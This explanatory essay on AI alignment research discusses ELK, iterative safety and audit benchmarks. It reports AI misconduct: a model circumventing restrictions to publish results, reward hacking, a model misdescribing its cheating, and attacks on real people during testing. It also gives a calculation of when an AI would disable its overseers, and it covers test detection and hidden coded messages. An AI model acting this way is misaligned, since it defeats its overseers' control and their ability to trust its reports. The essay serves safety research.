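Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities won't make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power, data and research effort increase gradually. This assumption allows the company to test its methods as it goes and discover which of its beliefs were wrong. The methods therefore only have to work for the AI that developers can foresee over the next several increases in scale, not for arbitrarily capable AI. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that some theoretical approaches might give stronger and more general guarantees, but they aren't sure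 these will be ready in time.

They can tolerate some surprises, as long as a sudden improvement doesn't take an AI from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably, and surprises aren't so frequent that dealing with them takes too many resources. Each improvement should also be confined to a narrow skill, so that the AI's other weaknesses limit what it can do with that skill.

Shah and colleagues draw their evidence partly from the history of technology, where large jumps are rare in areas that many people are already working to improve, and partly from language models. In one study they cite, researchers predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power that went into the model itself. In another, predictions for broad benchmarks over a tenfold increase in computing power were wrong by up to 20 points. Individual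 tasks are less predictable, but Shah and colleagues found only a few where a model had gone from guessing to more than 90% correct in one step. The two jumps they describe each followed an increase in training computation of about tenfold or more.

This is fairly good evidence about capabilities. But the third premise of the objection is about the method for controlling an AI, and this isn't evidence that such a method will keep working as the AI becomes more capable.

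The assumption also doesn't limit how fast AI improves from month to month. If AIs take over much of AI research, the research effort could grow explosively, and a huge advance within a few months would still count as continuous. Shah and colleagues accept this, and expect that AIs would then have to do much of the safety work so that the thought put into each advance keeps up with its size. Developers would have to rely on those AIs before they had finished working out how to tell whether AIs can be trusted.

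OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) describes a change of mind about the same question. The company used to think of AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as arriving at a single moment. To prepare for that moment, it treated its existing models as more dangerous than they looked, and so at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks people make the next system safe by learning from the current one. Under its policy of "iterative deployment", OpenAI releases models, watches how people use them, and applies the lessons to later ones. It admits that these lessons are useful but not definitive for future models.

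Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that the statement subtly tips the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (reported in Fortune, 2025). Gradualism doesn't require that, since someone can believe that progress is gradual and still want each model to stay in the laboratory until researchers have learned what they can from it there.

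### What small steps can teach about a reporter

Small steps help only if people can tell at each step whether the method still works. To test a reporter, developers need cases that fool the people who label its training data but not a slower, stronger check.

Suppose that guards label scenes from the vault by watching the footage, and that a team of jewellers sometimes spends a week examining the diamond. A thief might leave any of three fakes:

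| Fake diamond | Guards | Jewellers | What developers can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | Notice it | Notice it | Nothing, because an honest reporter and one that imitates the guards both report the theft |
| Good | Miss it | Notice it | Whether the reporter is imitating the guards |
| Perfect | Miss it | Miss it | Nothing, because nobody knows the right answer |

If the AI that runs the vault improves gradually, its plans will probably involve good fakes before perfect ones, and developers will have a chance to catch a human simulator. They won't have that chance if the AI goes straight from crude fakes to perfect ones.

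Developers could waste this chance by adding the jewellers' findings to the training data. As the builder-breaker game showed, the reporter might then learn to imitate the jewellers, and only a still stronger check would reveal it. Developers would learn more if they kept training on the guards' labels and used the jewellers' findings only to compare methods. If one penalty kept producing reporters that agreed with the jewellers as both the AI and the people improved, this would be evidence that the method leads to honesty rather than just imitation of whoever wrote the labels. Developers would then have some reason to trust the method at the next step, where they may have no stronger check.

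*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl et al., 2026) shows that no training strategy that uses feedback and depends only on an agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even when all the feedback is correct. The theorem doesn't rule out a method that usually produces honest reporters, or one that depends on how a reporter computes its answers, as several of ARC's penalties do.

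### Sudden failures from smooth progress

Human judgment may fail suddenly even if AI capability rises smoothly. The jewellers might catch nearly every fake until the forger knows slightly more than they do, and then catch almost none. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that even people who are optimistic about monitoring AIs typically expect it to break down at some point. This will happen when people with only untrusted advice can't recognize malicious behaviour even if someone points it out to them. Nobody knows when that will be. Since many methods depend on the same human judgment, they may well fail at around the same time.

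An AI's behaviour can also change abruptly for reasons of its own. Let $p$ be the probability that an attempt to disable its overseers would succeed, $G$ what the AI would gain from success, and $L$ what it would lose from failure. An AI that cares only about its expected gain will make the attempt when

$$pG > (1-p)L, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

If failure would be nine times as bad for the AI as success would be good, it attacks only when its chance of success, $p$, exceeds 90%. As $p$ rises from 85% to 95%, an AI that has never misbehaved begins to attack at the first opportunity. Its developers may have seen no failed attempts to learn from.

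Christiano discussed such shifts with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, in a December 2022 exchange that Conjecture later published. Christiano thought researchers could reproduce this one safely by putting an AI under an overseer who corrects it whenever it cheats, but whom a clever enough AI could incapacitate. The worrying result would be an AI that behaves well until it can disable the overseer, and then does so without any earlier failed attempts. He was almost certain that researchers could study reward hacking, where an AI gets a high score by cheating, in a laboratory beforehand. He put the chance at over 50% for AIs that behave well only to deceive their developers, assuming they turn out to be a problem at all.

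He also proposed avoiding any method that has a particular reason to break just as AI becomes catastrophic. A method that relies on people judging an AI's behaviour correctly has such a reason. Christiano acknowledged that training with human evaluators might reduce the risk of a takeover at first and fail only once AIs had passed the human level. Experiments on weaker AIs would then make the method look better than it is.

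Alfour was worried about AIs that use tools. He expected that an AI with internet access would start keeping notes there, and that this could change how it represents what it knows. Methods that look for all of a model's knowledge inside the network would then miss some of it. So would an ELK reporter, because it reads only the predictor's internal computation. Christiano asked why AIs would learn to evade such methods at about the same time as they became catastrophic, and Alfour answered that he expected this change to cause the catastrophe. Developers can at least investigate this problem early by giving weak models a notebook and checking whether their reporters get worse.

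### Keeping iteration possible

Some people who accept that iteration may fail conclude that researchers should focus on the worlds where it does, since people will probably survive in the others anyway. Supporters of iteration answer that nobody knows which kind of world we live in, and that our choices partly decide it. Developers are more likely to get a second try if they contain their models better, learn more from weak ones and prevent sudden self-improvement. It would be surprising if every possible way of making iteration safer failed. Getting alignment right without feedback also looks so difficult that even a modest chance of keeping iteration safe may be worth more effort.

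Max Harms tests this idea on a detailed example in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). He imagines Yunna, an AI about as capable as a thousand very clever people working together at high speed. Her developers have trained her to be *corrigible*, meaning that she accepts correction and shutdown, but their training data contain mistakes. They can read her reasoning in ordinary language, control how many copies of her run, and employ many specialists to look for problems. Harms asks whether such cautious people could gradually correct her remaining flaws. He thinks that trying to build a corrigible superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail, but he doesn't think anyone can know in advance that it must fail.

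Wentworth had argued that it must, and Harms groups his reasons into three dangers. He gives a sudden jump in capability a 25% chance of causing disaster, deception and other hidden problems 50%, and confusion about what corrigibility even is 70%. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is

$$0.75 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \approx 11\%.$$

He describes these numbers as thinking out loud. Part of his hope is that a roughly corrigible AI would help search its own mind for flaws. A critic commented that training could reward Yunna for *sounding* as if she had searched her mind, but not for doing so. Harms compared her to an algebra student. No single test proves that the student understands algebra, but each harder test the student passes is some evidence. The critic thought that people who reason this way are usually wrong about what their tests measure.

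Risk also builds up over successive models. If each of ten models independently has a 99% chance of going well, the chance that all ten do is about 90%. If each has a 90% chance, it falls to about 35%.

This complicates the advice to take smaller steps. Developers would have to take more of them, so the total risk falls only if halving a step more than halves its risk. If they split each of those ten 99% steps in two and each half has a 0.5% risk, the overall chance of success stays at about 90%. If each half has only a 0.25% risk, because small changes are much easier to understand, the overall chance rises to about 95%.

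The steps may not be independent. If the main danger is one flaw that all the models share, getting through the first few steps safely is evidence that the flaw isn't there, and the later steps are safer than these figures imply. But if later models are harder to check, a good record with early ones is much less reassuring.

### Failures that don't show the way to a repair

Iteration also works only if people who see a method fail can work out what to do instead. In 2026, Christiano estimated a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control would break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and he wouldn't bet on the breakdown itself providing much inspiration for a fix.

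He gives an example of why not. A model might break into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, to get a higher reward. A much smarter model might try to take over the US government for the same reason. Nothing interesting or conceptually surprising has to change between the two, so watching the whole progression might teach someone little more about how to stop it than seeing only the first break-in.

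One reader asked how alignment methods could break down later if they already fail to align today's models. Christiano replied that a method breaks down when developers can no longer use it to get competitive work from an AI without the AI taking over. Today's models aren't aligned, but he doesn't expect them to take over, and he thinks developers could push existing methods much harder. He sees a very good chance that the methods will never fundamentally break down but developers will still fall short because they apply them too poorly. He calls this possibility one of the main arguments against a project like ARC's, and someone worried about it might reasonably put more work into practical improvements than into new theory.

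His view has changed less since 2022 than it may seem. He argued then that experiments would teach researchers a lot about alignment, and he still wants most of the work to go into scientific understanding. But he doubts that people will invent a fundamentally new approach during the crisis in which they discover they need one. Immediate threats would take up most of their attention, and AI assistants might give them strategic advice that looked good but wasn't. He would therefore do some of the thinking about new approaches now.

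### A failure that developers caught in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a real example of iteration on a powerful model. It describes an internal model that could work on hard problems by itself for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The company's usual safety evaluations did not reveal some of the model's unwanted behaviour, which appeared only when staff began to use it under monitoring.

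The trouble came from the model's persistence. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one test, it was instructed to post its results only on an internal channel, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to publish results. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions meant to keep it off the public site. In other cases, each action looked acceptable by itself, but together they led to something nobody would have approved.

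OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that the model was getting worse at remembering its instructions during long tasks, and trained it to remember them better. It also added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can stop the model. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low in severity. It then restored limited access. When it published its account on 20 July, the model had been back in use for several weeks, and OpenAI had observed no serious evasion of the safeguards in that time.

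Supporters of iteration can fairly count this as a success, since monitored use revealed a failure that the tests had missed, and the developers fixed it. It also illustrates the critics' third premise on a small scale, because safeguards that had worked on less persistent models failed on a more persistent one. OpenAI could try again because it had limited the model's use and the model didn't prevent the pause.

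Even so, the company couldn't undo everything. It quickly withdrew the results the model had published, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen the new technique and were using it in their own entries. The leak did no harm because the technique was only a better way to train a small language model.

OpenAI could also make its repairs with familiar tools, namely more tests, more training and better monitoring. If a reporter turned out to be a human simulator and no known penalty fixed it, developers might need a new idea and would have to wait until someone had one. In 2022, Christiano expected concern about AI to delay development by three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and by one to two years in his median bad case. In 2026, he thought the world was less likely than not to delay uncontrollable AI by four years, even after dramatic evidence of severe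 risk.

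## Whether a wrong translation would be noticed

OpenAI's staff could repair their model in 2026 because they saw it misbehave. A human simulator would give them much less evidence of a problem, because people share its mistakes. Developers could test such a reporter for years without finding anything to fix.

### Problems that testing doesn't reveal

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) argues that iteration can break down in this way even if AI improves slowly and never deliberately deceives anyone. In its example, a software executive who worries about bugs pays developers for changes that lower the number of error messages on a dashboard, and docks their pay for changes that raise it. The developers soon stop having the software report errors. The dashboard looks better, but customers have as much trouble as before, and probably more as time goes on.

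Wentworth sees the same incentive in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI to behave in ways that people rate highly. In his view, this training removes some problems but makes the rest harder to see, because people systematically overlook certain mistakes and the training favours those mistakes. This can happen even with a weak AI.

If developers find a wrong answer from a reporter, correct the label and train again, the reporter may become more honest, or it may keep making only the mistakes they wouldn't notice. Either way, the repair would look successful to them. Wentworth thinks one of the most likely ways for alignment to fail is that a company sees some problems in advance and trains the AI until nobody can easily notice them.

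He considers the objection that organizations routinely reward people for hiding problems, yet humanity has survived. He answers that until now, people haven't had the technology to wipe themselves out easily. Hidden problems sometimes come to light, but usually after a disaster, which is too late if the disaster is irreversible.

In another of Wentworth's examples, nobody hides anything. Someone asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that fits in a garage. The generator works as promised, and its owner shares the plans online. It never occurs to the owner to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. The model would have answered yes, but it wasn't prompted to mention the risk. Testing wouldn't have helped, because the generator had no fault for a test to find. Testing can draw attention to a failure that happens during the test, but it doesn't generally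 tell people which questions to ask.

This example is also a problem for worst-case theory. A direct translator would have answered the question about bombs honestly, but only if someone had asked it. Solving ontology identification would make the answers trustworthy, but people would still have to think of the questions.

Wentworth doubts that having an AI suggest the questions would be enough. He imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder. One AI tells the lord that the powder will explode, and another says that the enemy is performing a strange ceremony that lets them see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough chemistry to judge between the AIs, even if they debate each other. He could try making the powder himself, but he'd be following a procedure he doesn't understand, on the advice of an AI he has no reason to trust.

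A commenter on the essay objected that how well iteration works is a matter of degree, because fields differ in how quickly they get feedback, how good it is and how often they can try again. The commenter added that people can often restate a problem to make it easier to iterate on, and gave ELK as an example because its formulation lets people test toy solutions and counterexamples. Someone replied in agreement that making hidden problems visible enough to iterate on is one of the main approaches, and the central reason interpretability is valuable. So the disagreement is mostly about how well anyone can make these problems visible.

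### How much a correct answer is worth

Let $H$ be the hypothesis that a reporter is a human simulator and $T$ the hypothesis that it's a direct translator. After seeing some answers, the odds between them are

$$\frac{P(H \mid \text{answers})}{P(T \mid \text{answers})} = \frac{P(H)}{P(T)} \times \frac{P(\text{answers} \mid H)}{P(\text{answers} \mid T)}.$$

In scenes that people can check, both reporters are always right. The last fraction is then 1, so no number of correct answers changes the odds.

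An experimenter can gather evidence about whether a reporter is a direct translator or a human simulator by planting cases whose truth only the experimenter knows. For example, they might stage thefts and false alarms, with fakes that would fool some of the people who write the labels. Suppose a direct translator gets all of these right and a human simulator gets 10% wrong. A human simulator would then answer 30 in a row correctly with probability $0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$. If the two hypotheses were equally likely at the start, 30 correct answers would lower the chance that the reporter is a human simulator from 50% to about 4%.

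Someone who was 90% sure of $H$ to begin with would still give it a 28% chance after those answers. Another 30 correct answers would bring that down to about 2%. So people who disagree strongly at the start can end up close together, provided they agree about how often a human simulator would fail on the planted cases. The result depends heavily on that number:

| Human simulator's error rate on planted cases | Chance of 30 correct answers in a row | Chance of a human simulator afterwards, from even odds |
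|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 4% |
| 5% | 21% | 18% |
| 1% | 74% | 43% |
| 0% | 100% | 50% |

Real predictors make mistakes, so a direct translator would sometimes be wrong too. If it were wrong on 2% of the planted cases, 30 correct answers would leave a 7% chance of a human simulator instead of 4%. One error among the 30 would raise that chance to 30%.

All of this assumes that the planted cases resemble the real ones. They may not, because someone has to understand a theft to stage it. A reporter that simulates the experimenter instead of the guards therefore belongs in the last row of the table. The reporter may also be able to distinguish planted cases from real ones, in which case we can infer little about its other answers from its answers to the planted cases.

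### Planting faked successes

The quirky models described earlier were one test with planted answers. In the same year, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, built a closer imitation of the SmartVault for *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). *Measurement tampering* means that an AI interferes with several measurements at once so that it appears to have done a task when it hasn't.

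Their vault is a list in a short computer program, and it starts with a diamond in it. A protector and a robber then take turns running code. At the end, three checks measure the hardness and shine of whatever is in the vault and look for the word "Diamond" in its description. A language model learns to predict the results of the checks, as the predictor in ARC's story learns to predict the footage. The task is to turn this model into one that detects whether the diamond is really there.

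Roger and colleagues divided the programs into two sets. In the trusted set, the checks always agree with the truth. In the untrusted set, all three checks sometimes pass although the diamond is gone, and the detector's training data don't show which cases these are. Each version of the dataset had 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 10% were faked successes and 40% were real successes. A detector that predicts whether the checks will pass is much like a human simulator, since it does perfectly on the trusted set. The researchers used the true answers only to score detectors and to train one classifier that showed how well a detector could possibly do.

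They made three other datasets with the same structure:

| Dataset | What a faked success looks like | How well detection worked |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | All three checks pass, but the diamond is gone | Four techniques clearly beat the simple methods |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | The auditor finds the money, but it was never made | The best technique helped but was far from perfect |
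| Texts edited according to a list of conditions | An edit suggests that a condition held when it didn't | The best technique helped but wasn't close to the ceiling |
| Computer functions with tests | The function passes every test but is wrong | No technique did much to close the gap |

The paper is inconsistent about the diamond data. According to its discussion of results, none of the techniques came close to the classifier trained on true answers, but according to a summary table, four did. The other results are less ambiguous. In the stories, some probes trained on the trusted cases did worse than chance, so they tended to rate the faked profits above the real ones. This is direct evidence that a detector trained on easy cases may not carry over to hard ones.

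The failure on computer functions is harder to interpret because the models may have contained little knowledge for a detector to find. They were poor at predicting the tests, and even the classifier trained on true answers did badly.

The technique that worked best on the stories looks for traces of failed tampering. When some checks pass and others don't, something may have interfered with only some of them. The researchers trained a probe to recognize these mixed cases, then used it on cases where every check passed. In this way, failed attempts, which people can see, help to expose successful ones. But the probe needs failed attempts to learn from, and an AI that interfered only when it was sure of success wouldn't produce any. Two of the four datasets also contain no failed attempts that leave strong evidence behind.

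Roger and colleagues call the diamond dataset their least realistic one and warn that a technique might succeed on it by exploiting patterns that real tampering wouldn't have.

### Planting hidden behaviours

Redwood's detectors were at least built to answer the right question. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an investigator can find a problem without being told what to look for, as the owner of the fusion generator would have had to. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere produced 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one version agrees with users who are wrong, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

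They implanted each behaviour in one of two ways, by training the model either on conversations in which it showed the behaviour or on documents that described it. They then trained each model not to reveal its behaviour, using one of two methods, which gives $14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56$ models.

The investigator was an AI agent that could chat with the model and use one additional tool at a time. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the implanted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations for each combination of model and tool.

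With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used a second AI to write many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read the model's internal activations did worse overall. Success was lowest on models trained on conversations and then given the stronger training against revealing themselves. The average success rate on these was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

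The agents often had the evidence but didn't know how to interpret it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results directly into its code. A tool that reads activations found a feature related to the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a strong hint, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it's easy to check whether evidence fits a guess but hard to come up with the right guess, which is close to Wentworth's point about questions.

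A tool can also narrow the search. Petri, an open-source program that tests a model in many simulated situations, came with 106 starting instructions, mostly about opportunities for serious sabotage. Agents that could read Petri's results found the model's habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents that only chatted with the model. But they found a strong concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60. Overall, the agents with Petri did slightly worse.

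These figures probably overstate the investigator's ability in some respects. It started from the premise that there was something to find, and it had ten guesses. Brief training to implant a behaviour also changes a small part of the model, in ways that may be easier to detect than a problem that arose on its own. But the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by the standards of 2026, and a better one might make more use of the evidence it had.

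Human teams have played the same game. In one earlier exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. In December 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a game that tested ten methods for catching models that deliberately underperform. Talking to the models without looking inside them wasn't enough to tell which ones were underperforming on purpose.

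A human simulator would be harder to catch than most of AuditBench's models in one important way. An investigator who thinks to ask about Russia can see the bias in the model's answer, but one who asks a human simulator about the right theft still gets a plausible answer and needs another way to find out what happened.

### When a model recognizes the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognize that it's being tested. A simple probe doesn't have this ability, but a reporter built from a capable language model might, and so might the model it reports on.

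A reporter might answer honestly when it recognizes a test and otherwise act as a human simulator. If it recognizes nine planted cases in ten, its error rate on planted cases falls from 10% to 1%. Thirty correct answers would then lower the probability that the reporter is such a simulator from 50% to only 43%, compared with 4% if it recognized none of the tests.

Models have become much more likely to notice tests. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 10–15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1–3% for earlier models. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the report that Anthropic published with a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found no extreme misalignment in early versions of that model. But they so often remarked on being tested that Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the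 model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

By December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) had warned that several properties people rely on to oversee AI were weakening. The technical report behind that warning, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), found that some were weakening faster than AISI had expected. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2, a new Anthropic model, considered whether it was being evaluated.

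A model that considers the possibility may not be convinced of it, and even if it is, it may still behave as it would anywhere else. We therefore can't use the 96% directly in the calculation above. We'd need to know how often awareness changes what the model does.

The forum writer cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic hasn't reported how much this awareness changes a model's behavior. Anthropic did look in Mythos 5.2's internal activations for signs that the model was treating a situation as a test. In 43% of audit transcripts, these signs seemed connected to a real choice the model made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic's report gives little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

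Another forum writer, peralice (2026), measured a change in behaviour directly in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of the same model, cheated in 34% of runs on a task that offered an obvious way to cheat. This fell to 7% when a sentence was added saying that the task was part of a benchmark that measures behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. A model may also respond differently when it is told about a test than when it infers one itself.

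The same post describes a wrong report that a person nearly missed. Fable 5.2 had cheated so rarely on most of a new benchmark that peralice wondered whether Anthropic had largely solved the problem. The automatic graders had flagged a few runs as cheating, but the model's account of its work suggested that the graders were mistaken. Reading the code showed that the model had misdescribed its solutions and given numbers slightly different from those in the code. Someone who relied only on the model's account would have overruled the graders.

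If a model can detect tests, it can also be hard to tell whether a fix has worked. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Newer models behaved better in later experiments. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the models improved because of better training or because they detected the evaluation. Neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but AISI couldn't rule out that they behaved differently because they detected the test.

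Bad behaviour is more informative than good behaviour here. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the July test in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it's in a simulation. For a reporter, this means that a wrong answer to a planted question should still worry developers, even though a right answer now reassures them less.

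### Making planted cases harder to recognize

Testers can try to make the planted cases more realistic. AISI built a tool on top of Petri to simulate the settings in which people really use a model. In April, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reported that none of the models tested could reliably tell the simulated cases from real ones. This is encouraging, and every test with planted cases needs this kind of check. The check has to be repeated for each new model, though, including Mythos 5.2, which came out seven months later.

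Apollo Research (2026) wants outside testers to have access to models' internals, partly because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. With that access, testers can look for this recognition in the model's activations, or suppress it and see whether the model behaves differently. But to do this they have to find the part of the model that represents "this is a test", which is a small ontology identification problem. It may be easier than finding the diamond, because testers can produce as many examples of tests as they like.

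Developers could also check real scenes by picking some at random after the reporter has answered and sending in the jewellers. The reporter can't tell which scenes will be checked, because nobody has chosen them when it answers. But serious thefts may be rare. If one real scene in 10,000 contains a theft, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. Even if the sample included a theft, the jewellers would miss it if the diamond had been replaced with a perfect fake.

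## What worst-case research has produced since 2021

Worst-case theorists work on cases like the perfect fake, where no jeweller can supply the right answer. Their programme has run for five years, long enough to compare its results with their expectations.

In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would be much closer either to solving ELK or to understanding why it is so difficult. Christiano himself was more cautious, giving about a 50% chance that ELK can be solved in the worst case at all and about a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

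### The prize contest

In early 2022, ARC invited the public to play the builder. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that could handle every counterexample described so far. If ARC posted a new counterexample during the contest, later entries had to handle it too. According to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, ARC consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu at the time, and it ran the contest mostly to find people to hire.

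ARC received 197 proposals. ARC's *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, totaling $274,000. A prize meant the entry had survived the counterexamples ARC had already listed. ARC then described new counterexamples to the main families of proposals, which covered about 90% of the entries. It didn't announce that any entry had solved the problem. At least one entrant thought ARC had misclassified a proposal and that ARC's counterexample didn't apply to it.

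One prize went to Sam Marks for proposing to penalize a reporter whose answers jump when the world has changed only a little. Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera faster on each attempt, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. The direct translator gives nearly the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts. The human simulator reports a theft on each of the first nine attempts, then reports that the diamond is safe on the tenth. The breaker replies that a predictor might store its information as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence is a small change in the predictor but can be a huge change in the world, so the direct translator's answers might jump more than the human simulator's.

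Another prize-winning strategy resembles gradualism. The builder trains a series of predictors, each slightly stronger than the last and with its own reporter, and requires each reporter to be a simple modification of the one before. The first predictor is so simple that its reporter is probably honest, and after that it may always be easier for the next reporter to stay honest than to become dishonest. ARC points out that many machine learning researchers hope for something similar.

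The counterexample is a predictor that begins to use a second, fundamentally different way of forecasting. For example, it might go from modelling the moving objects in the Game of Life to modelling individual cells. It can phase in the new method gradually, so that its forecasts improve smoothly, but an honest reporter needs a complete new translation as soon as the new method has any influence. Simulating a human may be simpler than learning that translation, so the result could be a reporter that is honest about some of the predictor's knowledge but not the rest, even though the predictor's capability never jumped.

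Some entries were defeated only by less plausible stories about how they could fail. The most common prize-winning idea was to reward a reporter for giving answers that help a second AI, for instance to guess the predictor's activations. A bad reporter could cheat by hiding coded information in its answers about things nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Entrants found ways to block simple codes, and ARC concedes that defeating these improved proposals requires an additional pessimistic assumption.

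Another idea was to compress the predictor's state so that it could still be used to answer questions but no longer revealed what a human would see. ARC replied that the best compression might encode what a human would believe. But the obvious way to compute that encoding involves listing every possible world, and ARC wasn't sure there was a feasible shortcut.

Some contest entrants also anticipated evaluation-conditioned training, which Harris and colleagues tested in 2026. The entrants suggested numbering the evaluators from careless to careful, training a model on all of them, and then asking for the answer of an evaluator far more careful than any in the data. ARC objected that the model might behave badly if given a number that could never have occurred in training. Harris and colleagues' small experiments partly succeeded, which makes the idea look more promising than the objection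 alone would suggest, but they don't show that a powerful predictor would behave well.

ARC learned some new tricks and counterexamples from the entries, but most entries explored approaches it had already considered. ARC had underestimated how often people would arrive at the same ideas.

### The reason behind a prediction

By the end of 2022, ARC had turned almost entirely to the idea it had liked best in 2021, which was to examine *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies this idea to the predictor itself. The method has three steps:

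1. Collect scenes in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the predictor's own computation, of why it forecasts a diamond in these scenes.
3. When it forecasts a diamond in a new scene, check whether the same explanation still accounts for the forecast.

A forecast of an undisturbed diamond is a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels have to form the right image, the views from several cameras have to match, and nothing can move from one frame to the next. If the predictor models atoms, light reflecting off a stable arrangement of them might explain this pattern.

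Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The image stays the same because the robber studied the diamond and built something that reflects light in the same way, so the usual explanation no longer applies. It doesn't apply even if the fake matches the diamond atom for atom. Normally the arrangement of atoms persists because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here a large disturbance left an identical arrangement behind.

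| What happens | Does the usual explanation apply? | Is the diamond safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | No | No |
| A thief makes the camera show old footage | No | No |
| The AI stops a thief in a way that no trusted scene contains | Perhaps not | Yes |

This approach is attractive because it requires only knowing that the diamond was safe in the trusted scenes and noticing when a forecast has a different cause. Nobody has to translate the predictor's whole model into human terms, or even find its variable for the diamond.

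In practice there would be many causes, and some of the trusted scenes might contain tampering that nobody noticed. Suppose there are $N$ separate reasons for the diamond to appear safe, and reason $k$ accounts for a share $p_k$ of the trusted scenes. People don't know which reasons are bad, but they chose the scenes carefully enough to be confident that the bad ones make up less than a small share $\varepsilon$. A set $S$ of reasons could then be the complete set of good ones if

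$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \ge (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k.$$

The method flags a new scene if it finds a set that passes this test but doesn't explain the scene's forecast. For example, suppose the diamond was undisturbed in 98% of the trusted scenes, a cleaner moved it and put it back in 1.99%, and someone tampered with the camera in 0.01%. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%, every set that passes must include the first two reasons but can leave out tampering. The method then accepts new scenes where a cleaner moved the diamond and put it back, and flags those where someone tampered with the camera. It would also flag any honest reason that was as rare as tampering.

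The last row of the table shows a more serious problem, which arises if nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted scenes. A clever new defence is then as unfamiliar as a theft. ARC suggested adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. Whether nobody comes or the AI stops a thief, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is safe. If a thief tampers with both, they agree for a different reason. The method could accept a new reason for the diamond to be safe but reject a new reason for the sensors to agree. ARC mostly postponed this idea until it knew what its explanations would look like.

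In 2022 it had no adequate definition of an explanation. Christiano also thought there was a good chance that finding explanations would turn out to be impossible. In the meantime, he encouraged experiments on problems such as detecting when a hidden trigger causes a model's output. He thought these were better targets for experiments than ELK itself, because existing models already posed hard versions of them but not of ELK.

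### A former researcher's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its plans. He explained his doubts in three posts, which ARC recommends to readers who want to understand the objections. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (Matolcsi, 2025) focuses on the plan for the vault.

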